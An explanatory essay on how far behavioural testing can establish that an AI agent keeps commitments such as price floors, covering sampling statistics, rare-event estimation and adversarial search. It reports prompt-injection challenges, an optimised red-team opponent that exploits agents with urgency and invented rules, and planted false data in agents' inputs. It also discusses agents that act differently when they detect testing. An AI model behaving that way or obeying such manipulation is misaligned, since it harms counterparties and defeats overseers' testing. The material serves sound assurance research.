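# What behavioral testing can show about an AI agent's commitment when others choose the situations it faces

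## Commitments, disclosed policies and who chooses the situation

An AI agent is software, today usually a large neural network with some tools attached, that acts for someone by doing things like answering messages, negotiating prices, placing orders and sending payments. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in response to what it receives. When an agent makes a deal with a person or another agent, an old bargaining problem arises. One side says that it will always keep to some condition, and the other has to decide whether to believe it. With software, unlike with a human negotiator, the doubting side can run the policy beforehand on as many invented situations as it likes. How much a clean record in those trials shows about the commitment depends a good deal on who chooses the situations the agent faces afterwards.

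### Why anyone would want to be bound

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, say that an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that it either cannot back out or would lose a lot by doing so. The commitment is *credible* when others believe the actor will follow through.

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) shows how a buyer can gain by limiting his own options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to him, and he wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more, any higher price would cost him over $21,000. The seller can see this and must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling noted that the seller might pay the third party to release the buyer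 from the bet, so the strength of a commitment depends on how hard it is to undo.

His list of devices includes a bargaining agent whose instructions are hard or impossible to change, provided the other side can see them. He was writing about human go-betweens, but the description fits software rather well.

Schelling treats the *promise* separately, as a commitment to the other party in the deal. People need one whenever the agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. His example is the corporation's legal "right" to be sued, which helps it borrow because few people would lend to a company that nobody could take to court.

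### What disclosure seems to offer

An owner who discloses an agent's policy appears to get Schelling's visible instructions with almost no effort. A *disclosed policy* is one that others may run on inputs they choose, or whose weights (the numbers that determine what a neural network computes) they may hold.

Game theorists have studied a pure version of this, called a *program game*. Each player submits a program, which receives the other programs' source code as input before it picks an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would rather that both cooperate. Suppose one player submits CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The other player can then do no better than submit CliqueBot too, because it defects against every other program. Tennenholtz proved the general result in 2004. As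 *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) states it, programs can sustain any feasible set of payoffs that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on them. Because even a trivial difference in code makes CliqueBot defect, later programs instead search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. One of these, the DupocBot of *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), cooperates with cooperative opponents, and no opponent can exploit it.

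Disclosing a policy is less useful when the policy is a trained network. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that source code has a structure a reader can follow, while a network's weights are a long, unstructured list of numbers that means nothing to another agent. They add that no general procedure can verify the behavior of arbitrary programs, by a result in logic known as Rice's theorem. For a network that takes inputs of limited length, the obstacle is the number of possible inputs rather than the theorem, since one could in principle try them all. A message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10^400 forms.

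Hammond and colleagues write that even if nobody can look inside a black-box agent, others can still run the same code many times on different inputs, before deployment or even before a single deal. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) builds a theory on this ability, assuming that each simulation has a cost. Hammond and colleagues found in 2025 that hardly anyone had studied the idea with real strategic agents. The approach also presupposes that the policy shown is the policy in use. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that *program equilibrium*, a stable outcome of a program game, becomes problematic when an owner can modify the code after the inspection.

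### Two deals

For example, an owner might put a selling agent online and declare that it will never agree to a price below 100. Buyers write to it in ordinary language. Each would gladly pay 90, so they gain from a breach and the owner loses.

Researchers already test agents in deals much like this one. A benchmark item in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) has an agent sell a 2019 Honda Civic, with an asking price of $15,000 and a floor of $12,000, to a buyer in an adversarial role. The floor is secret, and the agent fails if it even admits to having one. With a declared floor, the owner instead wants buyers to know the limit and stop pushing. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told seller agents the wholesale cost of each product and instructed them to reject any deal below it. Some still accepted deals below cost. Those models were from mid-2025 or earlier,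 and newer ones would probably follow a plain instruction more reliably against a buyer who isn't trying very hard.

Suppose a buyer prepays for an order and the agent has promised to deliver once it has the money. The owner would then do better to keep both the money and the goods, so the *committed party* (the agent or owner that makes the commitment) gains from a breach and the *counterparty* (whoever deals with it) loses. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes a similar, simplified deal in which Bob's robot approaches Alice with an investment. If she trusts it and it cooperates, each of them gets 20. If it defects, Bob gets 100 and Alice loses 100. Bob wants Alice's trust, so he has reason to make his robot easy to understand, or even to pay part of her testing costs. But he wants her trust whether or not he means to honor it. When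 simulation is costly, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes trusts the robot without simulating it and Bob sometimes sends one that defects, even though a simulation would have shown her exactly what it would do.

### A commitment as a condition

Let *s* be a situation and *a* the agent's action. A situation includes everything the policy receives as input when it acts, including the offer, its wording, the history of the exchange and any documents or tool results in the context. For an agent with a policy, a commitment consists of a kind of situation and a condition C(*s*, *a*) that the action must satisfy in every situation of that kind. A *breach* is an action that violates the condition. For the price floor, the kind is any exchange with a possible buyer, and the condition is that *a* is not an offer or an acceptance below 100. For the prepaid order, the kind is any situation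 whose record shows payment, and the condition is that *a* is a delivery. Most such policies involve chance, so the agent can act differently in the same situation. Let *b*(*s*) be the probability of a breach in situation *s*.

Putting it this way reveals problems early. For example, if the agent agrees to 100 and adds a voucher worth 15, it is unclear whether it has breached the commitment. Schelling described negotiators who escape commitments through this sort of quibble, confusing the terms until nobody can say what compliance would be. An owner who wants a testable commitment should define it by something a machine can check, such as the price field of the final contract, and specify what else counts toward the price.

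The prepaid order has a worse gap. The condition refers to the payment record because that is all the policy receives. If the owner's system never reports the payment to the policy, the buyer gets no goods even though the policy has not violated its commitment.

### Three different claims

After testing, the claim that the commitment holds may mean any of three things, and people often switch between them.

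- The failure rate is low. If situations come from some stated distribution *D*, the average of *b*(*s*) over *D* is small.
- The testers found no breach. They ran the policy on particular situations, and every action they saw satisfied the condition.
- No breach exists. *b*(*s*) is zero for every situation of the stated kind, whoever chooses it. This is a *worst-case guarantee*.

The worst-case guarantee implies the other two claims, but they don't imply it without further assumptions. Even if the failure rate is exactly zero, the agent could still breach the commitment in situations that *D* never produces.

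A game from November 2024 shows how little assurance the middle claim may give. Its organizers put an agent called Freysa in charge of a prize fund and instructed it never to hand the money over. Players paid for each message they sent. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who is usually skeptical of such contests when the prompt is secret, noted that anyone could inspect this agent's prompt and source code. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players made 482 attempts before one of them won the money, so it was true until the winning message that nobody had found a breach.

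Models have become much harder to fool since then. In June 2026 Willison (2026) reported on a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on the model Opus 4.6, and get it to leak a secret. People made some 6,000 attempts, more than twelve times as many as Freysa faced, and none succeeded. Willison takes this as a sign that the labs' training against such attacks is working. He still advises against relying on it where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, since 6,000 failures give "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated approach. That seems right, because a longer list of failed attacks is better evidence, but still evidence only that nobody has found a breach.

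### What testers get to see, and what a sample tells them

*Testers* are whoever examines the policy before others rely on it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access testers may have. With *black-box access*, they can only query the system and observe its outputs. With *white-box access*, they can also see its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients, which show how small changes would shift the result. White-box access allows stronger attacks.

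A tester can learn a lot from black-box access alone, repeating a query as often as the budget allows. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is correct for each input tested as long as the policy stays the same, because the same situation then gives the same probabilities of action in the test and in the deal. But the tests may not have included the situations that come up in the deal.

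Testers usually draw test situations independently from a single distribution, which makes them *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed). In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) work through a case with 1,000 tests. If a bad system has an independent 1% chance of misbehaving on each test, the probability that it passes all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000, so a clean run all but rules out such a system.

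A clean run of 1,000 tests does not rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, because a policy that fails that often still passes all 1,000 about one time in twenty. With a higher rate, a clean run would occur less than 5% of the time, so the tester can be "95% confident" that the rate is below 0.3%. The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure, not the chance that the agent keeps its word, and it holds only for the distribution that the tester drew from. Kovařík and colleagues call their version of this argument the naive safety case because it takes the system's behavior as fixed and ignores the possibility that the system acts differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

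### Who picks the situation

With the price floor, the buyer writes the messages, so the counterparty chooses most of the situation and has a strong incentive to choose one that favors the buyer. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) automated such a counterparty with a search procedure that improved an opponent's prompts against a fixed agent, using only the opponent's profit as feedback. In one of its games, two players split 100 and each has costs of 30, so a deal creates a surplus of 40. Either player can refuse and get zero. Before the search, the opponent's average surplus was between 20 and 22, about half the total. Afterwards it was above 40 against five of the six models tested, so on average those agents accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal. The winning messages mostly relied on urgency and invented rules, and many would have passed a filter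 that screens for attacks.

The concern with the prepaid order is the *committed party*, the agent's owner. The buyer may choose the words of the order, but the owner runs the system around the agent and can influence what the policy receives after the payment: the notes in its context, the state of the stock list and the moment at which it has to act. An owner who knows of a situation in which the policy fails to deliver can arrange for it to occur without changing the weights, even if buyers tested the same policy that the agent runs. The owner may even have built the failure in. Kovařík and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesels, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode until they ended.

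Someone outside the deal can also choose the situation an agent faces. Agents read web pages and call outside tools, and Wang and colleagues list manipulated web content and tool results among the channels through which others can steer them. A *third party* with its own reasons to want a breach, such as a rival dealer who wants the seller to lose money, might plant a false market report where the selling agent will look up prices. With the prepaid order, a faulty feed from the courier could show the parcel as already delivered, though the courier may have no wish to cause a breach.

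Often nobody deliberately chooses the situations an agent faces, and customers just bring their own questions. A failure rate measured on past customers is then a fair guide to the next ones. The rate stops being a fair guide when an interested party can find a single situation where the agent fails and present it every time.

A buyer who finds an odd phrasing that gets the selling agent to accept 80, below its committed price, has good reason to keep quiet. If the owner hears of it, the owner will fix the agent. Until then, the buyer can use the phrasing again or sell it to others. The public record shows no breach, because the only outsiders who know of it are those who profit from it. Schelling saw that a commitment that rests on reputation needs publicity, and that both the initial offer and the final outcome have to be known. A quiet sale at 80 hides the outcome. Freysa's players could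 not reuse or sell a successful message, because the first one emptied the fund and ended the game. The prepaid order also differs, because a buyer who has paid and received nothing will complain loudly. An absence of complaints is therefore some evidence that an agent delivers, but much weaker evidence that it holds its price.

There are four main views of what testing can establish about commitments like these. One relies on random testing to estimate a failure rate. Another relies on adversarial search, in which testers deliberately look for a breach. A third uses consistency tests, which change the input in a known way, such as rewording the same offer, and check that the action changes or stays the same as it should. The fourth uses interactive proofs, in which the committed party must convince a verifier who does not trust it. The views disagree about what happens when an interested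 party picks the situation, who can search harder, which arrangements let test results apply to later dealings, and how much assurance a commitment needs.

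## The case for random testing

Engineers have spent decades deciding whether software is fit to shut down a reactor or fly an aircraft, and many of them hold that all assurance is a matter of probability. On their view, a buyer cannot be certain that an agent will deliver a prepaid order, because nobody has that certainty about any complex machine. Testers can instead draw situations at random from a distribution that resembles the agent's real work, count the breaches, and report a failure rate with a stated level of confidence.

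A program's failures can be described with probabilities, even though software doesn't wear out and a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until somebody fixes the fault. Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the uncertainty comes from the environment. Nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive, so the user sees failures at random even if the program is deterministic. An AI agent usually adds randomness of its own.

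A counterparty who relies on a mathematical proof also accepts some chance of error. Littlewood notes that proofs can contain mistakes, and that a correct proof covers only the formal specification, which may differ from what people wanted. A proof that the price field never falls below 100 would not help an owner who forgot about vouchers. The chance of such errors is usually harder to quantify than a failure rate.

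### What a clean run supports

Let *p* be the failure rate. The agent gets through one test without a breach with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 0.3% limit for 1,000 clean tests is the *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. For any other *n*, testers solve the same equation:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

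Suppose the owner of the selling agent runs it on 3,000 sample conversations and it never agrees to a price below 100. This result supports a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. But if the failure rate is 0.1% and the agent then deals with 10,000 buyers, it will sell below its floor ten times on average, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 22,000.

The true rate may be much lower than 0.1%, or even zero, but 3,000 clean tests are not enough to show it. For the agent to have a 95% chance of getting through 10,000 dealings without a breach, its failure rate can be no higher than about 5 in a million. Testers would need about 580,000 tests without a failure to support that. Meeting this standard takes nearly 60 times as many tests as the number of dealings to be covered, so an agent that becomes popular can end up with too few tests even if its policy hasn't changed.

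All these figures depend on the assumption that the test situations come from the same distribution as the situations the agent will face in use, which no longer holds when an interested party picks them.

Engineers have run tests on this scale. Littlewood describes the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain when something goes wrong. To be 99% confident that such a system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, testers must see it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. For 1 in 10,000, they must see about 46,000. Before the plant opened, experts reviewed the evidence, including heavy testing and an analysis of the code, and agreed that it supported a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but not the originally required 1 in 10,000. The regulators could accept this only because a second look at the rest of the plant showed that 1 in 1,000 was good enough.

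### When a few tests fail

The rule of three applies only when no test fails. With some breaches, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, a method from 1934. If they observe *k* breaches in *n* tests, the upper limit is the *p* at which *k* or fewer breaches would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*) = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* tests fail. With *k* = 0, the sum has one term and the equation becomes the earlier one. The table below gives results for the selling agent.

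| Breaches in 3,000 tests | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Tests needed, with this many breaches, to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | about 7,750 |

Testers who also want a lower limit split the 5% chance of error between the two limits. For two breaches in 3,000 tests, the interval runs from about 0.008% to 0.24%, so the upper limit is about thirty times the lower one.

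The interval is called "exact" because it contains the true failure rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, whatever the sample size or the true rate. The more familiar interval, which approximates the results with a bell curve, is unreliable for rare events. If 20 tests produce no breaches, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the agent never fails.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper-Pearson limits to decide whether to accept an AI agent from a vendor who allows only black-box access. GS and colleagues trained agents with four algorithms on each of three simulated robot tasks and ran each of the twelve agents for 10,000 independent episodes. An agent passed if the upper limit on its failure rate was at most 5%. Even with no noise in the simulation, only two passed. One of them never exceeded its safety limit in 10,000 episodes, and GS and colleagues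 report an upper limit of 0.04% on its failure rate at 90% confidence.

The plain formula would give about 0.0002. Their figure is higher because they tested each agent under nine combinations of noise and wanted all nine limits to hold together with 90% confidence, so each limit had to meet a stricter standard. An owner who tests ten commitments and wants to make a joint claim would also have to hold each limit to a stricter standard. Noise also raised the failure rate of the other agent that passed, from 2.9% of episodes without noise to 68% with strong noise in both its sensors and its actions.

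GS and colleagues' definition of failure is useful for commitments too. An agent that quits early breaks no safety rules, so they also count an episode as a failure if the agent doesn't complete the task. Similarly, a selling agent that turns down every offer never sells below its price floor. However, GS and colleagues tested small networks steering simulated robots, which received a far narrower range of inputs than an agent that reads messages from strangers.

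An owner who finds a breach will usually want to fix it and keep adding to the same test count. Littlewood advises treating the repaired program as new and counting only the tests since the last fix, because the fix may have introduced a worse fault. This advice seems at least as sound for a neural network, since retraining it to prevent one breach changes weights that also affect its other behavior.

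### Kinds of situation that never came up

A failure rate is an average over the whole distribution. Testers may also want to know how much of the agent's future work will be unlike anything in the tests. I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953 and credited the idea to Turing. If testers sort their *n* situations into kinds and *s* of those kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next situation is of a new kind is roughly *s*/*n*.

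For example, suppose the owner samples 200 conversations with buyers. In 80 the buyer simply haggles, 50 are requests for a bulk discount, 30 mention a competitor's lower price, 20 ask for free delivery and 12 bring up an earlier refund. The other 8 are each of a different kind, such as one buyer writing in Portuguese and another attaching an old invoice. Because eight kinds appeared only once, an estimated 8/200, or 4%, of future conversations will be of kinds the sample didn't include. The owner should expect about 400 of these in the next 10,000 conversations.

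If a kind of situation comes up with probability *q*, the probability that it is still missing after *n* tests is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so it adds *q*(1 − *q*)^*n* to the chance that the next situation is of a new kind. The probability that it appeared exactly once is *nq*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1), so it adds *q*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1) to the average value of *s*/*n*. The second amount is slightly larger, so adding up over all kinds shows that *s*/*n* slightly overestimates the chance of a new kind on average.

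*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimate to software releases and checks it by simulation. With 20 equally common defects and 25 user reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, and the true chance of meeting an undiscovered defect averaged 27.7%. The paper describes *s*/*n* as a conservative upper bound, which is true only on average. In individual samples of 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true chance only 53% of the time, so a counterparty shouldn't treat it as a 95% confidence limit.

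The 4% in the example estimates how much of the agent's work testers would have to judge without a directly comparable case. It isn't a failure rate either. If the agent kept to its floor in all 200 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on its failure rate, and this already allows for the new kinds of conversation. The limit can be lower than 4% because the agent also held its price in the eight unusual conversations, which is some evidence that it would do so in other unusual ones. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the measure to kinds that appeared in the sample too few times to be reliable, so that a system could decline to act in them.

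Testers can also count kinds of failure instead of kinds of situation. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) do this for AI agents in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They reason that a developer can fix or plan for the failures that tests reveal, so the remaining worry is a new kind of failure. They tried their method on about 5,000 sessions between real users and coding agents, using a language model to sort the failures into 538 kinds. Testers needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The selling agent's 3,000 clean tests supported a limit a hundred times lower because they checked only one narrow condition, the price floor, while a coding agent can go wrong in hundreds of ways.

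Li and colleagues also deal with a problem in the simpler formulas, which assume that testers choose the number of tests in advance. In practice, testers look at the results as they come in and stop when the figure is good enough, which makes the stated confidence too high. In the solution, a gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets against the claim that the chance of a new failure is at least *u*. In the simplest version, each test without a new failure multiplies his money by 1 + *u*, and each new failure multiplies it by *u*. If the claim is true, his money doesn't grow on average, and the probability that he ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. So if he reaches 20 dollars, testers can reject the claim with 95% confidence, however often they looked.

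With *u* at 0.1% and no failures, the bettor reaches his target after about 3,000 tests, almost exactly as many as the rule of three requires. An early failure would nearly bankrupt him, so Li and colleagues spread the money over many bets of different sizes that start at different times.

Developers of language models have also begun to take test situations from actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) starts from anonymized conversations with an earlier model, keeps the beginning of each, and has the new model write the next reply. The misbehavior rates in these replies predicted the rates after release better than estimates from conversations that testers had chosen because they were adversarial. The new model also suspected a test about as often as it did in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. This eases the worry of Kovařík and colleagues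 about systems that behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, although a model that gives no sign of its suspicion could still behave differently.

### One failure in a billion

In 1993, two NASA researchers used the same arithmetic to argue that testing cannot provide the assurance people most want. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10^10 hours on average before it fails. Testers can shorten the wait by running several copies at once, and stopping at the first failure gives these expected durations:

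| Copies on test | Expected duration of the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^10 hours (1,141,550 years) |
| 10 | 10^9 hours (114,155 years) |
| 100 | 10^8 hours (11,415 years) |
| 10,000 | 10^6 hours (114 years) |

The shortest possible test stops at the first failure, but Butler and Finelli point out that this leaves very large statistical errors, so a satisfactory test would take even longer.

They reject two ways to avoid the wait. The first is to extrapolate from the record of repairs. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 as testers removed bugs, and a curve fitted to the data predicts further improvement. But flight software that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability below 3 × 10^−15 per input. On the fitted curve, testers would reach this after removing 23 bugs, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years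 to appear.

The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. An owner who has three language models check each other's decisions should probably expect the same, especially if the models were trained on much of the same text.

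The objection is weaker for an AI agent that can be tested much faster than it is used. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure extreme reliability in a slow system that they can test quickly. In their example, a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test needs a little over a year of testing instead of a million years. A selling agent is slow in this sense, since a computer can simulate a day's conversations in minutes and run thousands of copies in parallel. If a simulated conversation costs one cent, a failure-free run that supports a failure rate below one in a million costs about $30,000, and one in a billion costs about $30 million. A business with many customers could afford the first. The second makes sense only where one breach would be ruinous, and there testers would want methods for estimating rare events from fewer runs.

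Even a very low breach rate is not enough if a single breach could do unlimited damage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling cannot put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures in that case, because the damaging event may be too rare to detect. For a price floor, the owner can limit the damage by capping the size of an order.

### What other evidence adds

Counterparties usually know something about an agent before the tests. They may know who built it, how, and how the previous version did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how much such knowledge can add to test results. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and updates it using the test results.

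They begin with an observer who considers all failure rates equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). However long the system has run without failing, the observer therefore gives it even odds of running that long again. Counting dealings instead of hours, after 3,000 clean tests the observer would give the selling agent a 3,000/13,000 chance, or 23%, of getting through 10,000 dealings without a breach. This is far better than the 1 in 22,000 at a failure rate of 0.1%, because the observer also gives weight to lower rates, but it is still a poor basis for relying on the agent never to breach.

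For an observer with real prior beliefs, represented by *a* and *b*, the probability becomes ((*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that should have an even chance of running for a million hours but can be tested for only a thousand. They ask what an observer must have believed before the test to conclude that the system meets this requirement. In their most favorable example, the observer already thought there was a 46% chance that it would last a million hours. The thousand hours of testing raised this to 50%, so nearly all of the confidence came from the prior belief.

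Such a belief needs its own support, and a builder's record provides only a little. Suppose a firm has built *n* agents by the same method and all of them met the required standard. If we started out knowing nothing about the method, the probability that the next agent will meet the standard is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new agent falls short. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the new agent is like the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. It also assumes that someone verified that the earlier agents met the standard, which is the original problem again when the required failure rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good record and a long clean test together justify more confidence than either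 alone, but not dramatically more.

It is better to design the surroundings so that a modest failure rate is enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants, which don't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Plants that need greater reliability must get it from separate safety mechanisms. At Sizewell B, a much simpler hard-wired system backs up the 100,000 lines of software. Littlewood shows how to calculate the chance that both systems fail. Suppose tests support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the complex system, and engineers put the chance that the simple one contains any fault at 1 in 100. Even if a faulty backup would fail exactly when the main system does, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million, as long as the main system's failures are unrelated to whether the backup is faulty.

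An owner could protect the price floor in the same way, with a few lines of ordinary code that reject any contract below 100. A prepaid order is harder to protect, because blocking forbidden actions doesn't make the agent ship the goods.

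## Estimating breaches too rare to sample

An owner who wants a 95% chance of 10,000 dealings without a breach needs about 580,000 clean tests. For a million dealings, the owner needs about 58 million. Random testing can use far fewer tests and still estimate a failure rate for a stated distribution, if testers run most tests on situations where a breach is more likely and then correct the estimate for this uneven sampling.

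A breach can be rare because the situation that causes it hardly ever arises, as when a selling agent breaks its commitment only in response to one odd kind of message. It can also be rare because the agent acts partly by chance and breaks its commitment only one time in a million in a common situation. The probability of a breach in situation *s*, written *b*(*s*), is high in the first case and low in the second, but both can add the same amount to the failure rate.

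Plain sampling is a poor way to estimate rare breach rates. If testers see *k* breaches, the typical error in their estimate is about 1/√*k* of the estimate. They need about 100 breaches to get the error down to 10%, so if the breach rate is one in a million, they need about 100 million tests.

### Importance sampling

Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of situation *s* in the agent's real work. In importance sampling, testers draw situations from a different distribution *q*, in which breaches are more common. A situation that is 50 times as common under *q* as in real work then counts for a fiftieth:

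failure rate = average over tests drawn from *q* of [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) if the agent breached, 0 if it didn't]

Suppose one buyer in 100,000 claims to be from the owner's accounts department, and the selling agent gives way to a fifth of these buyers. The breach rate is then 2 in a million conversations. If testers change the mix so that one simulated buyer in ten makes this claim, these buyers are 10,000 times as common as in real use, so each breach is given a weight of 1/10,000. In 1,000 conversations, testers would see about 100 of these buyers and 20 breaches, which gives an estimate of 20 × (1/10,000) / 1,000, or 2 in a million. The typical error is about 22%. Plain sampling would need about 10 million conversations to get the same error.

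This works because the testers knew which situation to test. Suppose the agent also gives way whenever a buyer attaches an invoice in Portuguese, and that this too happens once in 100,000 conversations. The true failure rate would then be 12 in a million. But the testers' 1,000 conversations almost certainly include no such invoice, so they would still report about 2 in a million.

Importance sampling is *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many repetitions. Here, the average is right only because about one run in a hundred would include the invoice and produce an estimate of over 1,000 in a million. The estimates from all the other runs would be too low.

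### Multilevel splitting

With splitting, testers approach a rare event in stages. They need a score that shows how close a conversation came to a breach, such as how far the agent moved toward a price below 100. They start with *N* conversations from the real distribution and keep the tenth with the highest scores. They copy these until they have *N* again. Then they make small random changes to each copy, chosen so that the copies still follow the original distribution, and reject any change that takes a copy back below the score it had to reach. They repeat this until the conversations they keep are breaches. The failure rate is the product of the probabilities at each stage:

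P(breach) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(breach, given the last level)

A one-in-a-million event takes six stages of one in ten. In each stage, the squared relative error is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1*N*), or 9/*N*. If the stages are independent, these roughly add up, which gives 54/*N* for all six. For a relative error of 10%, this sum has to be 0.01, so *N* is 5,400 and the six stages need about 32,000 samples in total. The same calculation for other probabilities gives these figures:

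| Probability of a breach | Stages of one in ten | Samples with splitting | Samples with direct testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 8,100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 32,400 | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | 72,900 | 100 billion |

The table leaves out the runs needed to move the samples. A fresh copy is identical to its original and adds no information until testers have changed it many times, running the agent again after each change. If each copy needs 100 changes, the one-in-a-million estimate takes about 3 million runs, which is still about a thirtieth of the number direct testing needs.

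Splitting also depends on a score that rises gradually as a conversation nears a breach. If a buyer can talk an agent down from 120 to 110 and then to 101, testers can see which conversations are getting closer. They can't do this with an agent that holds firm at 120 unless the buyer types a certain password, because no conversation looks closer to a breach than any other.

### Extrapolating from activations

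Importance sampling and splitting, as described so far, both require testers to find situations that cause a breach. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that this makes importance sampling at least as hard as searching for a breach directly. They also tried estimating the probability from the network's activations, which doesn't require finding an example.

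A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest setting, writes the one with the highest score. Suppose the selling agent accepts an offer by writing "Deal". Testers can run the agent on ordinary low offers and record how far the score for "Deal" falls below the highest score each time. Even if the agent never writes "Deal", they can fit a curve to these shortfalls, most simply a bell curve, and use it to estimate the chance that the shortfall disappears.

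Wu and Hilton's better method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each run's whole set of final activations into the part along the direction that leads most easily to the target token and everything else. The method treats the two parts as independent, so testers can combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other. With 65,536 runs, they get about 4.3 billion combinations and can count how many would produce the target token.

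Wu and Hilton use a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input to illustrate why someone might want to estimate an output's probability without finding inputs that produce it. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string. Importance sampling would therefore fail, but we can easily estimate the probability of any given string as 1 in 2^256 by treating the output as random.

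An owner might also use such an estimate in training. The standard practice is to train the agent on inputs that testers have found to cause a breach. With an estimate based on activations, the owner could instead adjust the network to lower the estimate, without first finding such an input.

### Results on toy models

Wu and Hilton's paper, which began this line of work on language models, used models with one, two or four layers, while the models behind today's agents have dozens. Because the models were so small, Wu and Hilton could find the correct probabilities by brute force, running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and each of eight input distributions. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate them. Plain sampling with so few runs would almost always give an estimate of zero.

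Both of Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. One importance sampling method adjusts the probability of each input token separately, and it did better on the smaller models. The other changes one token at a time in a long random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together, and it did better on the larger models. Wu and Hilton think larger models depend more on such combinations. If so, estimation is likely to get harder as models grow.

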